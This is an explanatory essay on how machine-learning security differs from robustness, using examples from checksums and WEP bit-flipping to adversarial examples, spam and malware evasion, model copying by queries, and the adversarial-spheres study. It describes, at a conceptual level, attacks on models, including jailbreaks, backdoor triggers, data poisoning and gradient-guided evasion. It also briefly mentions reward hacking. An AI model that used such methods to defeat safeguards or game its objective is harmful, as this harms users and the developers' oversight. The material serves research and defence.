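# Security and robustness in machine learning: the difference an adversary makes

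## Accidents, attacks and the terms needed to compare them

Security and robustness are two fields of machine-learning research that study how systems fail. Robustness research deals with failures caused by changed conditions, such as fog in front of a camera, a hospital's switch to a different scanner, or slang missing from a text filter's training examples. Security research deals with failures that someone causes deliberately, such as by wording a spam message to get past the filter. The wrong output can look identical in both cases, and the two fields share much of their mathematics. They differ in whether there is an adversary, an agent that chooses its actions to cause the failure. Engineers made this distinction in older technologies before they applied it to machine learning, and a message sent over a noisy wire is a simple example.

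### One message, protected in two ways

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) gives the example of Alice sending Bob a message over a line that sometimes corrupts bits. She computes a short number from the message, called a checksum, and attaches it. Bob runs the same calculation on the message he receives and compares the two numbers. If noise has changed the message, the numbers will almost always differ, and Bob throws the message away.

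Essentially random data will pass a k-bit check by luck with probability 1/2^k, according to *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms* (Koopman, Driscoll and Hall, 2015), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration. For a 32-bit checksum, that is about one chance in 4.3 billion. The figure applies to heavily scrambled data, where the choice of checksum formula hardly matters. When noise flips only a few bits, the formula matters a great deal, and a good one does better than luck. The common choice is CRC-32, a cyclic redundancy check, which treats the message as a long polynomial and keeps the remainder after dividing it by a fixed one. *Internet Protocol Small Computer System Interface (iSCSI) Cyclic Redundancy Check (CRC)/Checksum Considerations* (Sheinwald, Satran and colleagues, 2002) reports that any two valid frames of the greatest length Ethernet allows,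 12,144 bits, differ in at least four places under CRC-32. The check therefore detects any noise that flips one, two or three bits in such a frame.

All of this depends on a fault model, an assumption about where errors come from. Koopman and colleagues assume that bit errors are random and independent of one another, and they warn that their general results may not apply to a system whose errors follow a pattern. Every code has some error patterns that it cannot detect. Sheinwald and colleagues explain that a CRC misses an error exactly when the pattern of flipped bits is itself a valid message with a valid checksum. An 8,000-bit message with a 32-bit checksum has 8,032 bits in total. Noise can corrupt these in 2^8032 − 1 ways, of which 2^8000 − 1, or almost exactly 1 in 2^32, are undetectable. Noise escapes detection only if it produces one of these patterns by chance.

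An attacker, whom Lin and colleagues call Eve, writes the message she wants Bob to receive, runs the public formula on it and attaches the result, so Bob's check passes every time. The undetectable patterns are still just as rare, but their rarity protects Bob only against a process that does not search for them.

A message authentication code uses a secret key to detect deliberate changes to a message. Alice computes a tag S = MAC(m, k) from the message m and a key k that only she and Bob hold, and Bob recomputes the tag with his copy of the key. Even if Eve knows the formula, the message and the tag, she can do little better than guess the tag for a different message, provided the code is well designed. Each guess at a 32-bit tag has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being right. These are roughly the odds that the checksum gave Alice against noise, but Eve can keep guessing, which is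 one reason real systems often use longer tags. The protection fails if Eve steals the key, and a tag alone does not stop her from recording an old message and sending it again.

The usual example of using a checksum where a keyed code was needed is Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), the original encryption scheme of the 802.11 standard for wireless networks. In *Intercepting Mobile Communications*, Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner (2001) list three goals of the protocol: to keep data confidential, to control access to the network and to prevent tampering with messages. The designers used a CRC-32 checksum for the last of these.

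There is a complication, because WEP encrypted the checksum together with the message. Eve could not simply read a packet, change it and recompute the number, and one might think that encryption supplied the secret that the checksum lacked. It did not. WEP's cipher, RC4, produces a long string of pseudo-random bits, the keystream K, and combines it with the packet by exclusive-or (⊕), an operation that flips a bit of the packet wherever the keystream has a one. CRCs are linear with respect to the same operation: c(x ⊕ y) = c(x) ⊕ c(y), where c is the checksum. Suppose Eve intercepts the ciphertext C = K ⊕ ⟨M, c(M)⟩, the encrypted form of an unknown message M and its checksum. She chooses a pattern Δ of bits to flip, computes c(Δ), and sends

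C′ = C ⊕ ⟨Δ, c(Δ)⟩ = K ⊕ ⟨M ⊕ Δ, c(M ⊕ Δ)⟩.

Bob decrypts this to the altered message M ⊕ Δ and finds a correct checksum on it. Eve has done this without learning the message or the key. Borisov and colleagues also show that she can flip bits in a packet's destination address, so that the wireless access point decrypts the packet and forwards it to a machine she controls. The weakness in the check on tampering therefore also lets her read users' messages.

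A nonlinear checksum would block the bit-flipping above, but Borisov and colleagues describe another attack that works against any checksum without a key. If Eve knows the full contents of one packet, she can recover its keystream and use it to encrypt her own packets, with checksums she has computed herself. They conclude that only a keyed authentication code is strong enough. *Message Authentication in WEP*, a slide from a talk on the protocol, notes that a lower layer already carried a CRC against random errors, so the WEP checksum was hardly needed against accidents, and it could not stop attacks. WEP is therefore a sound example of the mistake, as long as the attack is not described as Eve merely recomputing an unencrypted checksum.

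### Models, data and robustness

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with numbers, called parameters, that a computer has adjusted to fit a set of examples, the training data. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into "spam" and "legitimate". Developers keep other examples aside as test data, and a classifier's accuracy is the share of these that it labels correctly.

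That accuracy figure depends on an assumption, much as a checksum depends on a fault model. It predicts performance in use only if the training examples, test examples and later inputs are all drawn independently from the same probability distribution. In practice they often are not. For example, a model trained on pictures from one camera may do badly on pictures from another. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Robustness is the ability to keep performing under changed or unusual conditions, and a robustness problem is a failure under those conditions that nobody is trying to cause.

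A security problem is a failure that an adversary seeks, or can be expected to seek. Accidents and attacks may produce the same failure, so the neutral term "violation" is used here for any breach of a property that a system is required to keep, such as correct labelling, secrecy of data or refusal of certain requests. In the medical example of Lin and colleagues, a model may misread an X-ray because of an artefact in the image, or because an attacker has corrupted its training data to skew the diagnoses. The patient gets a wrong diagnosis either way, but the hospital needs different remedies. More varied images and better checks on image quality help with artefacts, while protecting against the attacker requires control over who can alter the data.

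Much of the literature calls this the distinction between "safety" and "security". Lin and colleagues define AI safety as the property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define AI security as resilience against intentional attacks, so that the system keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability. They divide a security problem into three parts: an asset worth protecting, an adversary who wants to do something to it, and a vulnerability that the adversary can exploit. Without an adversary, the vulnerability is a weakness that chance may or may not expose. Some sources use the terms differently. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, for example, counts malicious use among the risks to safety.

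Robustness is one of several properties that safety requires. Lin and colleagues list it alongside alignment with human values, transparency and means of shutting a system down. Even a perfectly robust model can be unsafe if it reliably pursues a badly chosen goal.

The word "robustness" is also used in both safety and security, which causes a good deal of confusion. Lin and colleagues classify robustness to natural distribution shift under safety and "adversarial robustness" under security. Adversarial robustness is better understood as a measurement of how well a model performs on inputs optimised to make it fail. A researcher can measure it in a laboratory on a model that nobody wants to attack. A low score reveals a weakness, but whether that weakness is a security problem depends on facts outside the laboratory.

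### Two lines of research

The engineering of critical computer systems had split into separate traditions before machine learning, and Rushby (1993) surveyed them in *Critical System Properties*. Fault-tolerant computing began with hardware, where components fail at random. One standard remedy is to have several components perform the same computation and take a majority vote. This works if the components fail independently or very nearly so. Rushby considers that assumption reasonable for physical faults but more doubtful for software mistakes, since separately written programs may share an error. Safety engineering developed from the analysis of hazards, and the security community had its own methods. Jean-Claude Laprie had proposed "dependability" in the 1980s as a term to cover them all, but Rushby still found the relation between safety and security "much debated".

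Worst-case design is older than machine-learning security and does not by itself imply an attacker. Engineers in the fault-tolerance tradition sometimes planned for Byzantine faults, in which a broken component may do anything, including show different symptoms to different observers. Preparing for such faults can reduce the number of simpler faults a system survives. In Rushby's example, a system with four redundant components can survive one fault of any kind or, if organised differently, up to three simple crashes but no other fault.

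Other writers of the same period emphasised malice. Burns, McDermid and Dobson, in *On the Meaning of Safety and Security* (1992), tied safety to failures that do harm directly and security to failures that let other people do harm. In *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), Anderson and Needham contrasted ordinary engineers, who guard against bad luck, with the designer of a cryptographic protocol, who has to assume a network that goes wrong in the subtlest way at the least convenient moment. The separation lasted long enough that Paul (2015), in *On The Meaning Of Security For Safety (S4S)*, could still write that safety engineering "traditionally leaves out malevolent behaviour". He credited the September 2001 attacks and Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, with changing that.

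Security research on machine learning began in areas where adversaries were already active. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018) dates the first major papers to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, studied spam filters. The filters were linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each word in a message. A spammer could defeat them by misspelling a few words typical of spam and adding a few typical of honest mail, while keeping the message readable. Real spammers were doing this too, and they kept adapting. In 2005 they moved their text into attached images. Filter designers responded with signatures of known images and software that reads text in pictures, so spammers covered the images with random noise, much like the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots.

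Malware detectors followed a similar course, and nonlinearity did not protect them, as Biggio and Roli recount. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy had succeeded on only 0.025% of malicious PDF files against a nonlinear classifier, and suggested that the nonlinearity itself gave protection. Biggio and Roli's group followed the classifier's gradient, the direction in which a change to the input moves the classifier's score fastest, until malicious inputs passed as harmless. Šrndić and Laskov later used the same attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

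At about the same time, another group arrived at nearly the same technique for a different reason. Szegedy and colleagues, in a paper first circulated in December 2013, wanted to find out what neural networks learn about images and had no attacker in mind. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would alter the network's label, expecting to see changes in the background or in the shape of the object. The changes they found were almost invisible. Biggio and Roli, who give this account of the motives, belong to the older line of research and have a claim of priority to defend, but they cite a talk in which Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the neural-network paper, explains the difference in the same way.

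The two purposes led to two different optimisation problems. Both involve an original input x, an altered input x′, the classifier's decision f and the distance d between two inputs. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest d(x, x′) such that f(x′) ≠ f(x), which is a sensible way to measure how unstable a network is. The attacker in the malware work has a limit, d(x, x′) ≤ d_max, and within it looks for the x′ that the classifier gets wrong with the greatest confidence. A spammer gains nothing from making the smallest possible change, because she wants a message that gets past the filter by a wide margin and still sells the product.

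Later researchers often failed to distinguish instability from security. The neural-network result drew enormous interest, and researchers in computer vision and security began to treat it as a threat, proposing attacks and defences. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers in two years. Many of these papers dated the field to 2014 and repeated what spam and malware researchers already knew. For example, distillation, a well-known defence, was defeated by attacks computed on a surrogate, a stand-in model that the attacker trains, but the spam and malware researchers had already published that idea. According to Biggio and Roli, this period also gave rise to the belief that an adversarial example, an input designed to make a model err, must involve only a barely perceptible change. The belief came from a study of instability, but much of the later work applied it when evaluating security,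 and critics have asked which real attacker would be bound by it.

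## The criterion: an agent who seeks a violation

Asking which real attacker would settle for a barely perceptible change means asking what the attacker wants. The usual distinction between security and robustness also starts with that question. It defines a security problem as a failure that an adversary seeks or can be expected to seek. This definition has three parts: the agent, the seeking and the violation. The example of a road sign shows what each part contributes.

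### One misread stop sign

Suppose a driverless car fails to stop at a junction because someone has put a sticker on the stop sign to make the car's vision model read it as a speed-limit sign. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien et al., 2019) describes a classifier, built by researchers, that mistook US stop signs for speed limits only when they carried a special sticker. The imagined case is a security problem because an agent wants the car to go wrong, and the car breaches a requirement when it does.

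If the sticker were a splash of mud, the model might make the same mistake and put the passengers in the same danger, but there would be no agent. This would be an ordinary robustness problem. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that driverless cars must in any case cope with stop signs that have blown over in the wind and junctions where the sign is missing.

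An agent may also be present without seeking the violation. Gilmer and colleagues mention pedestrians wearing shirts with road signs on them. A passing self-driving car may misread a speed-limit shirt as a real sign, but the wearer did not choose it for that purpose, so the problem is still one of robustness. If she learns of the effect and wears the shirt to hold up traffic, the problem becomes one of security, even though the camera records the same picture.

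Finally, suppose the road authority decides that traffic no longer needs to stop at the junction, and a worker replaces the stop sign with a different sign. He deliberately acts to change how cars behave, and the model's output changes as he intended. But nobody requires cars to stop there anymore, so there is no violation. If the definition didn't require a violation, every user who words a request carefully to get a better answer would count as an attacker.

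The verdict can also depend on the requirement being considered. If a vandal knocks the sign flat, the model has no sign to misread and makes no labelling error, but the car still drives through the junction. Gilmer and colleagues note that knocking down the sign takes much less effort than designing a subtle sticker, needs no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. A study that counts only labelling errors would miss this failure. The carmaker has to ensure that the car stops where it should, and correct labels are one means to that.

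The agent need not be malicious. Schneier's *Beyond Fear* (2003) describes security as preventing harm from the "intentional and unwarranted actions of others" and assigns protection against unintentional actions to safety. *All Security Involves Trade-offs*, a set of reader's notes on his argument, adds that attackers may be police as well as criminals. *Exploiting AI for Attacks* (Schröer, Pajola and colleagues, 2025) allows for an adversary that is not a physical person and whose goal is not malicious.

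Schneier's word "unwarranted" helps with the common case of an engineer who attacks her own company's model to find its weaknesses. She uses an attacker's methods, which, as Schröer and colleagues say, developers can also use to strengthen a model. But she has the owner's permission, so she is only standing in for an adversary. A weakness she finds is a security problem if we can expect someone without permission to look for it too.

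### How the literature states the criterion

Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a model to make a mistake, a definition they take from an earlier blog post by Ian Goodfellow and others. They add that the important thing is that an adversary supplied the input, which need not be special in itself.

"Supplied" is a better word than "designed", because an attacker can seek a violation by picking from inputs that already exist. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the adversary submits an ordinary, unaltered input and hopes that the model will get it wrong. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog, have done this for fun, fooling it with a granola bar and a traffic cone.

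This definition covers inputs only, so it does not help with a stolen model. Siva Kumar and colleagues classify whole failures instead. A failure is intentional if an active adversary causes it while trying to subvert the system for her own ends, such as getting a wrong classification, private training data or a copy of the algorithm. They list eleven kinds of attack and six kinds of unintended failure. The group tried out the scheme with teams across Microsoft and 23 outside partners. Microsoft then changed its development process so that engineers building machine-learning systems can consult a threat model before deployment.

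Their definition of unintentional failure is less successful. They describe it as a system's producing a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". That fits reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designer did not intend, but their examples also include fog, and a model that mislabels a foggy photograph is simply wrong. Defining unintentional failure as failure that nobody is seeking would fit the whole list better. It would also cover an odd item on the list, "natural adversarial examples", which are unaltered inputs that researchers find by searching for ones a model gets wrong, without anyone attacking it.

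Lin and colleagues' scheme of asset, adversary and vulnerability describes a system before anything has gone wrong, so it is the most useful of these statements for planning. They also observe that weaknesses can move from one category to the other. For example, a model's predictable bias, which they count as a safety flaw, becomes a security problem if someone exploits it to spread targeted disinformation, even though the software has not changed.

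### Two rivals: access, and what needs protecting

People who come to machine learning from ordinary computer security may expect an attacker to be someone who gets in where she has no right to be. Siva Kumar and colleagues often saw software developers and lawyers translate machine-learning failures into familiar attacks such as the theft of data. They therefore recorded, for each of their eleven attacks, whether it violates the traditional notion of access or authorisation. Seven do not:

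- altering an input to change the answer;
- contaminating the training data;
- recovering private features from a model's answers;
- working out whether a given record was in the training data;
- copying a model by querying it;
- repurposing a model for a task its maker did not intend;
- placing adversarial examples in the physical world, such as eyewear that fools face recognition.

In one case, researchers copied a credit-risk model from the company BigML in under ten minutes, using 1,150 queries of a kind that any user could send. The remaining four attacks involve a dishonest supplier who extracts a customer's data, tampering with models that others download, hidden triggers planted by whoever trains the model, and ordinary software bugs. Whether the dishonest supplier has broken any rule of access may depend on the contract.

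Unauthorised access is not always an attack on the model either. An employee might open a folder of training data that he has no right to see and delete some files by mistake. The company has a security problem with its folders, but he was not trying to make the model worse.

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, suggest another way to distinguish safety from security. They compare the two on four dimensions: what each protects, what threats it assumes, how it frames problems mathematically, and how governments and courts deal with it. The second is the criterion already described, which separates accidents from adversaries. On the first, they say that safety typically prevents a system from harming the world outside it, while security protects the system itself.

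This helps in the debate over jailbreaks, inputs that get a chatbot to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Critics see little to worry about, because a jailbroken chatbot's instructions for building a bomb are too naive to be dangerous. Qi and colleagues answer that the refusal is itself a property of the system, and that breaking it is a security failure however poor the instructions are. Studying the refusal by itself also prepares developers for more capable models, whose answers may be less naive. This argument is sound, and it is a good reason to define a violation separately from the harm that may follow.

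This distinction works less well as a test of which problems belong to security. A faulty memory chip that corrupts a model's parameters damages the system itself, even though no attacker is involved. The sticker on the stop sign is an attack, but the harm occurs outside the system. Qi and colleagues treat cases like the sticker as a chain of events in which an adversary compromises the system (a security failure) and the system then hurts someone (a safety failure). But mud on the sign can lead to the same crash, and the only difference between the two chains is the adversary. Their description of security refers to "malicious external actors", so this rival criterion also includes an adversary.

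Problems can also be sorted by their remedies. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of systems that plan and act in several steps, adopts the definitions of Lin and colleagues but discusses robustness together with safety because they share defences, such as constraints on what a system may do. It discusses security together with privacy because they share access policies, encryption and monitoring. The survey offers this grouping as a way to organise material, not as a competing definition. That seems right, because one remedy can address both kinds of problem. For example, slowing down when it is unsure of a sign makes a car safer whether the sign is obscured by mud or altered with stickers.

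### Small and surprising changes

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need the change to an input to be undetectable, and they could not find a compelling one. In many of their examples the attacker benefits from subtlety, for example through deniability or more time before anyone notices, but does not need it. Their search gives little support to a test that looks only at the input and counts any label flip caused by a change no human would notice as a security problem. That test follows from the belief that an adversarial example must be a tiny change to a correctly handled input.

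Their clearest example is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and must get past a system that recognises copyrighted video. He can crop the picture or film a television screen. His viewers will notice but won't mind, since they want to watch the fight. Image spam fits the assumption that attackers make only small changes even less well, because the spammer makes the whole image from scratch, so there is no original to compare it with.

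An experiment in the same paper shows that protection against small changes may be worth little. Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading defence of the time for MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. It was designed to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in the value of any pixel. They ignored that limit and altered the background as much as they liked, leaving the digit perfectly readable, and the defence failed every time. In another test, they drew a line across the image at a random angle. This required no knowledge of the model and took a median of six attempts to produce an error.

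It is hard to measure how small a change is. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard for a person to see, but for most images it is a large change by the usual measures of distance. Surprise is no better as a test, because models also fail in surprising ways without an adversary. Gilmer and colleagues cite work in which moving one object in the background of a scene occasionally caused a detector to miss or mislabel other objects. The same thing could happen on a road without anyone intending it.

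### Worst-case methods with no attacker

The most tempting rival is mathematical. Qi and colleagues say that safety problems can often take the form of minimising average risk, while security problems are "inherently minimax games". Let L(f(x), y) be the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model f is on an input x whose correct label is y. The average risk is

E[L(f(x), y)],

where E means the average over examples drawn from the data distribution. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give a common worst-case version, which can be written

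E[max L(f(x′), y)], where the maximum is over all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ d_max.

For each example, this quantity uses the most damaging altered input x′ within the permitted distance. Training a model to minimise it is a minimax problem, because x′ is chosen to maximise the same quantity.

The formula does not specify who chooses x′. It may be an attacker, a researcher, or nobody, in which case the maximum describes the worst possible outcome within the limit. Carlini and colleagues give three common reasons for studying defences against adversarial examples, and only one involves a real attacker. Another is to find rare failures. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing it, whereas a deliberate search may find it. The third is to compare machines with people, because small changes that reduce a model's accuracy to the level of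 guessing suggest that it makes decisions very differently from a person.

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) applies this to driving. A researcher may want to know how a driverless car copes with the worst possible scene even if she doubts that anyone would try to cause a crash. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same two motives for worst-case tests of chatbots. The security motive is to obtain a guarantee against every attack the threat model allows, and the scientific motive is to study how networks behave regardless of any particular attack method.

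The presence of an adversary and the choice of method are therefore separate questions, and all four combinations occur.

| | Worst-case method | Average-case method |
|---|---|---|
| **Adversary present** | Searching for rewritten versions of a malicious program that still work and that a malware detector misses | Training a chatbot to refuse a fixed collection of prohibited requests |
| **Adversary absent** | Searching for the road scene that a car's vision system handles worst, when no one is expected to attack it | Measuring a model's accuracy on photographs with fog or noise |

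The chatbot example comes from Qi and colleagues themselves. Developers collect requests that users might make and that the model should refuse, then train the model to lower the risk on that collection. Some users will be adversaries, but the risk is an average over a fixed set of examples. This is often just bad security, as jailbreaks show, but an average can also be the right measure of what an attacker achieves. In the test set attack, the attacker's chance of success with each ordinary input is the model's ordinary error rate. Gilmer and colleagues found that many defences against small changes raise that rate, which makes this attack easier. They also praise a spam filter that Sculley, Wachman and Brodley designed to cope with deliberate misspellings. It could still fail in the worst case, but it dealt with the misspellings that spammers were using at the time.

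Worst-case analysis also has drawbacks when there is no attacker. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone should want a stop-sign classifier that resists imperceptible changes but does worse on the unaltered signs that cars encounter. The worst-case formula above is also less pessimistic than it looks, because it averages over starting points and so doesn't cover an attacker who can choose the most favourable one.

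Schneider (2007) says in *Schneider on Security* that it is an oversimplification to assume a fault-tolerant design will survive attackers because it survives Byzantine faults, the worst behaviour a broken component can show. One difficulty is that such designs tolerate only a few faulty components, and an attacker who has found a flaw in one copy of a program can try it on all the others.

### Can anyone observe intent?

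One objection to a criterion that depends on what someone seeks is that nobody can observe another person's intentions. A sticker on a stop sign might be an attack or an advertisement, and if we can't tell which, the distinction may be useless in practice even if it is clear in theory.

Anderson and Shumailov (2021), in *Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning*, begin by observing that people and animals constantly infer intent. A dog, for example, can tell being kicked from being stumbled over. They argue that human intentions show in behaviour except when people take care to deceive. Machines are harder to read. When Shumailov tried to walk past a food-delivery robot near the Berkeley campus, it sped up and kept bumping into him until he stepped off the pavement, while a face on its screen smiled throughout. Anderson and Shumailov say that a robot's intent is in some sense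 its programmer's, but this was little help to Shumailov during the encounter.

Some human cases are unclear as well. Qi and colleagues describe a grey area of casual users who give a system harmful inputs out of curiosity or for amusement, and mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that failed in 2016. The criterion settles some of these cases, since a user who tries to make a chatbot say something vile is seeking a violation, even if he does it for amusement, while one who types something odd to see what happens is not. Other users half hope for a bad answer, and no definition will classify them cleanly.

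A designer works before any violation has happened, so she has no particular person's intent to examine. She needs to know whether someone would benefit from a violation and whether that person could reach the system. Carlini and colleagues expect adversaries wherever people gain from a system's misbehaviour. They doubt that the much-discussed attack on road signs meets this condition, since there may be little money in harming driverless cars. But people can have other motives. Anderson and Shumailov report that angry residents in California and Arizona have slashed the tyres of driverless cars and thrown rocks at them. They can imagine student pranksters chalking signs on the road, but suggest that people with a real grievance, such as couriers who fear losing their work, might simply step into a vehicle's path. On this evidence, a designer should treat deliberate obstruction as a security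 problem now and give imperceptible stickers a lower priority.

Answering the same questions sometimes shows that an attack is unlikely. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a statistical malware detector that sorts programs already known to be malicious and sends them to the right experts. An attacker could probably fool it but would gain little by doing so.

The system may have to act before anyone knows what is going on. Anderson and Shumailov argue that detecting an attack is usually much easier than building a model that resists it, and describe a method called the Taboo Trap. The developer declares certain internal states of a model off limits and trains the model to avoid them on normal data. If the model enters one of these states in use, the system raises an alarm and can act more cautiously. A car, for example, might slow down and stop. The alarm detects unfamiliar inputs,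 not intent, so an innocent but very strange scene might also set it off. This hardly matters for a car that only has to decide whether to slow down, but an attacker could exploit the caution by setting off alarms all over a city.

An investigator does have to infer intent, because blame and punishment depend on it. She infers it from motive, opportunity and the improbability of an accident, as the police do with a suspicious death. Anderson and Shumailov give the example, in a footnote, of civilian drones, which must carry software that keeps them out of restricted airspace. Defeating that software takes about as much effort as breaking the restrictions on a smartphone. They regard a drone over Gatwick airport as clear evidence of criminal intent, presumably because someone must have defeated the software. An investigator would still want to rule out a software fault. A sticker that matches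 a model's hidden trigger would also be evidence of intent, and finding it on several signs would make that evidence stronger.

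## How deliberate search changes the risk from a rare error

Whether someone is searching for failures matters most when failures are rare. An engineer can use a low failure rate to predict fairly well how often her system will fail by accident, since each accidental failure has to arise separately. She can predict much less about an attacker, because he needs to find only one failure he can reuse, and he can often search for it far more effectively than by trying inputs at random.

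### One error in a million

Suppose a website's filter lets through one prohibited image in a million. If people who are not trying to beat the filter post a million such images, the site can expect one miss. Now suppose an attacker submits random prohibited images until one gets past. If each try succeeds with probability q, then n tries all fail with probability (1 − q)^n, so he finds at least one error with probability

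1 − (1 − q)^n.

With q at one in a million and n at a million, this comes to about 63%. Three million tries bring it to 95%.

The ordinary users had the same 63% chance of causing at least one miss, so the attacker has no advantage so far. But the next million images from ordinary users will produce about one more miss, while the attacker can send the successful image another million times and may get a million misses. The filter hasn't changed, and its error rate on ordinary images is still one in a million.

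The calculation assumes that the tries are independent and that the images come from the same population as those used to measure the error rate. A million near-copies of one picture would probably pass or fail together, so the formula would not apply to them. The calculation also assumes that the error is repeatable. This is often true, because many classifiers always give the same answer to the same input. But if the misses came from random hardware glitches, an image that got through once would have only a one-in-a-million chance of getting through again.

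The attacker must also be able to tell whether a try has worked, and be free to keep trying. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a social media site might ban a user the first time he tries to upload a pornographic image. He would then need a million accounts to make a million tries. If he has his own copy of the model, he can test images on it without risking a ban. At a thousand tries a second, he would finish the million in under 17 minutes, and he would upload only the image that works.

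### Using the errors that are already there

Most image classifiers fail much more often than once in a million. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used an ordinarily trained model that correctly labels 95% of the test pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. Someone who shows it random test pictures will need 20 on average to find an error, and has a better than even chance of finding one within 14.

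This is the test set attack, which Gilmer and colleagues use as a check on research into defences. Every defence they surveyed made some errors on its test set, so every one was open to the attack unless the rules set for the attacker forbade it. They add that much of that research assumes the attacker has access to the test data, and such an attacker could feed in test examples until the model got one wrong.

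The attack is limited because the attacker cannot choose which errors he finds. Any error will do for a vandal who just wants a wrong answer, but a man who wants to post one particular photograph of his former partner gains nothing from learning that the filter misses a different one. He has to change the photograph he has, and for that he needs to know which changes affect the filter's decision.

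### Why a chosen direction beats a random one

A colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel, so an image x with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. A linear classifier, the kind used in early spam filters, computes a weighted total of these numbers plus a constant, w·x + b, and gives one answer if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. The points where the result is zero form a flat boundary between the two answers. If an image is a distance r from this boundary, the shortest path across runs parallel to the list of weights w, so an attacker who knows w can change the answer by moving the image just over r along that path.

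Random noise moves the image in a random direction. If that direction makes an angle θ with w, a change of size t brings the image closer to the boundary, or takes it further away, by only t|cos θ|. Even if we let the noise go forwards or backwards along its line, whichever is useful, it crosses the boundary only when

t = r / |cos θ|.

For a random vector of length 1, cos θ is the component along w. The squares of the d components add up to 1, and all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. The typical size of cos θ is therefore 1/√d, and the noise must have length about r√d to move a distance r along w.

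If a classifier's decision boundary is nearly flat around an input with d dimensions, random noise typically has to be about √d times as large as the smallest adversarial change to alter the output, because almost all of the noise goes in directions that don't affect the classifier. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove a version of this with explicit bounds. A standard colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three channels, has d = 150,528, so the factor is about 388. Individual directions vary widely. Half of them need noise more than about 1.5 times this large, and one in twenty needs less than about half as much.

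Fawzi and colleagues also consider an attacker with less freedom, who can choose the best change only within a random set of m directions. He then needs a change of about r√(d/m). If he controls 1% of the directions, that is only ten times the minimum, which may still be too small to see. They tested this formula on four neural networks, and the measured sizes were on average within about 10% of the prediction, even when m was 1% of d. In a demonstration, they restricted the change to faint mixtures of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various sizes and positions. The altered picture looked the same as the original, but the network classified it as a pineapple.

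Neural networks are not linear, so the proof also requires the boundary between two classes to be nearly flat close to the image. Fawzi and colleagues support this with two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of real networks, which look flat except where several classes meet. They did not measure the curvature in all dimensions because it is hard to estimate. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), describes the same pattern, in which the boundary is far from the image in most random slices but very close in some directions for virtually any image.

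The attacker still has to find a good direction. If he has the model, he can compute the gradient. If he can only query a linear classifier, but it returns its numerical total, he can change one input number at a time and work out each weight from the change in the total. For the image above, this takes 150,529 queries, fewer than the million blind tries in the earlier example, and he can then use the weights to attack any image.

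### Errors too rare to meet by chance

*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) examines how rare an error can be and still be easy to find, using an artificial problem for which every correct answer is known. The data are points in 500-dimensional space. Half lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, and the model has to classify each point by the sphere it lies on.

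"Adversarial Spheres" describes a neural network trained on 50 million points to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. The network made no errors on 20 million new points. A search for errors then started from random points and moved each one step by step in the direction that made the network do worse, returning it to its own sphere after every step. Any error the search found was therefore a legitimate data point that could have turned up in the test. On the inner sphere, the search found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from random points, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

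Gilmer, Metz and colleagues put this network's error rate at less than one in 10 million. *Motivating the Rules of the Game*, a later paper that shares two authors with the spheres paper, described errors being found reliably when the error rate was below one in 100 million. Twenty million samples are too few to establish that this network's rate is that low, but the spheres paper also includes a second network with a far lower estimated error rate.

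The second network is simple enough to show where the errors are. With a suitable choice of axes, it computes

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

from a point's coordinates z and answers "inner sphere" if the total is below 1. On the inner sphere the squared coordinates add up to 1, so the total is a weighted average of the α's. A random point spreads its weight over all 500 axes, and the total comes out close to the plain average of the α's. If that average is comfortably below 1, the network is almost always right about the inner sphere, even if many individual α's are too large. But take a point that lies exactly on an axis whose α is above 1. All the weight now falls on that one α, and the network gets the point wrong.

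When Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained this network on a million examples, 325 of its 500 α's were outside the range that guarantees correct answers. It still made no mistakes on 20 million random points, and they estimated its error rate at about 10^−20, using an approximation that may be poor for such rare events. If the estimate is right, someone trying a million random points per second would need about three million years, on average, to find an error, but someone who knows the α's can write down a misclassified point immediately.

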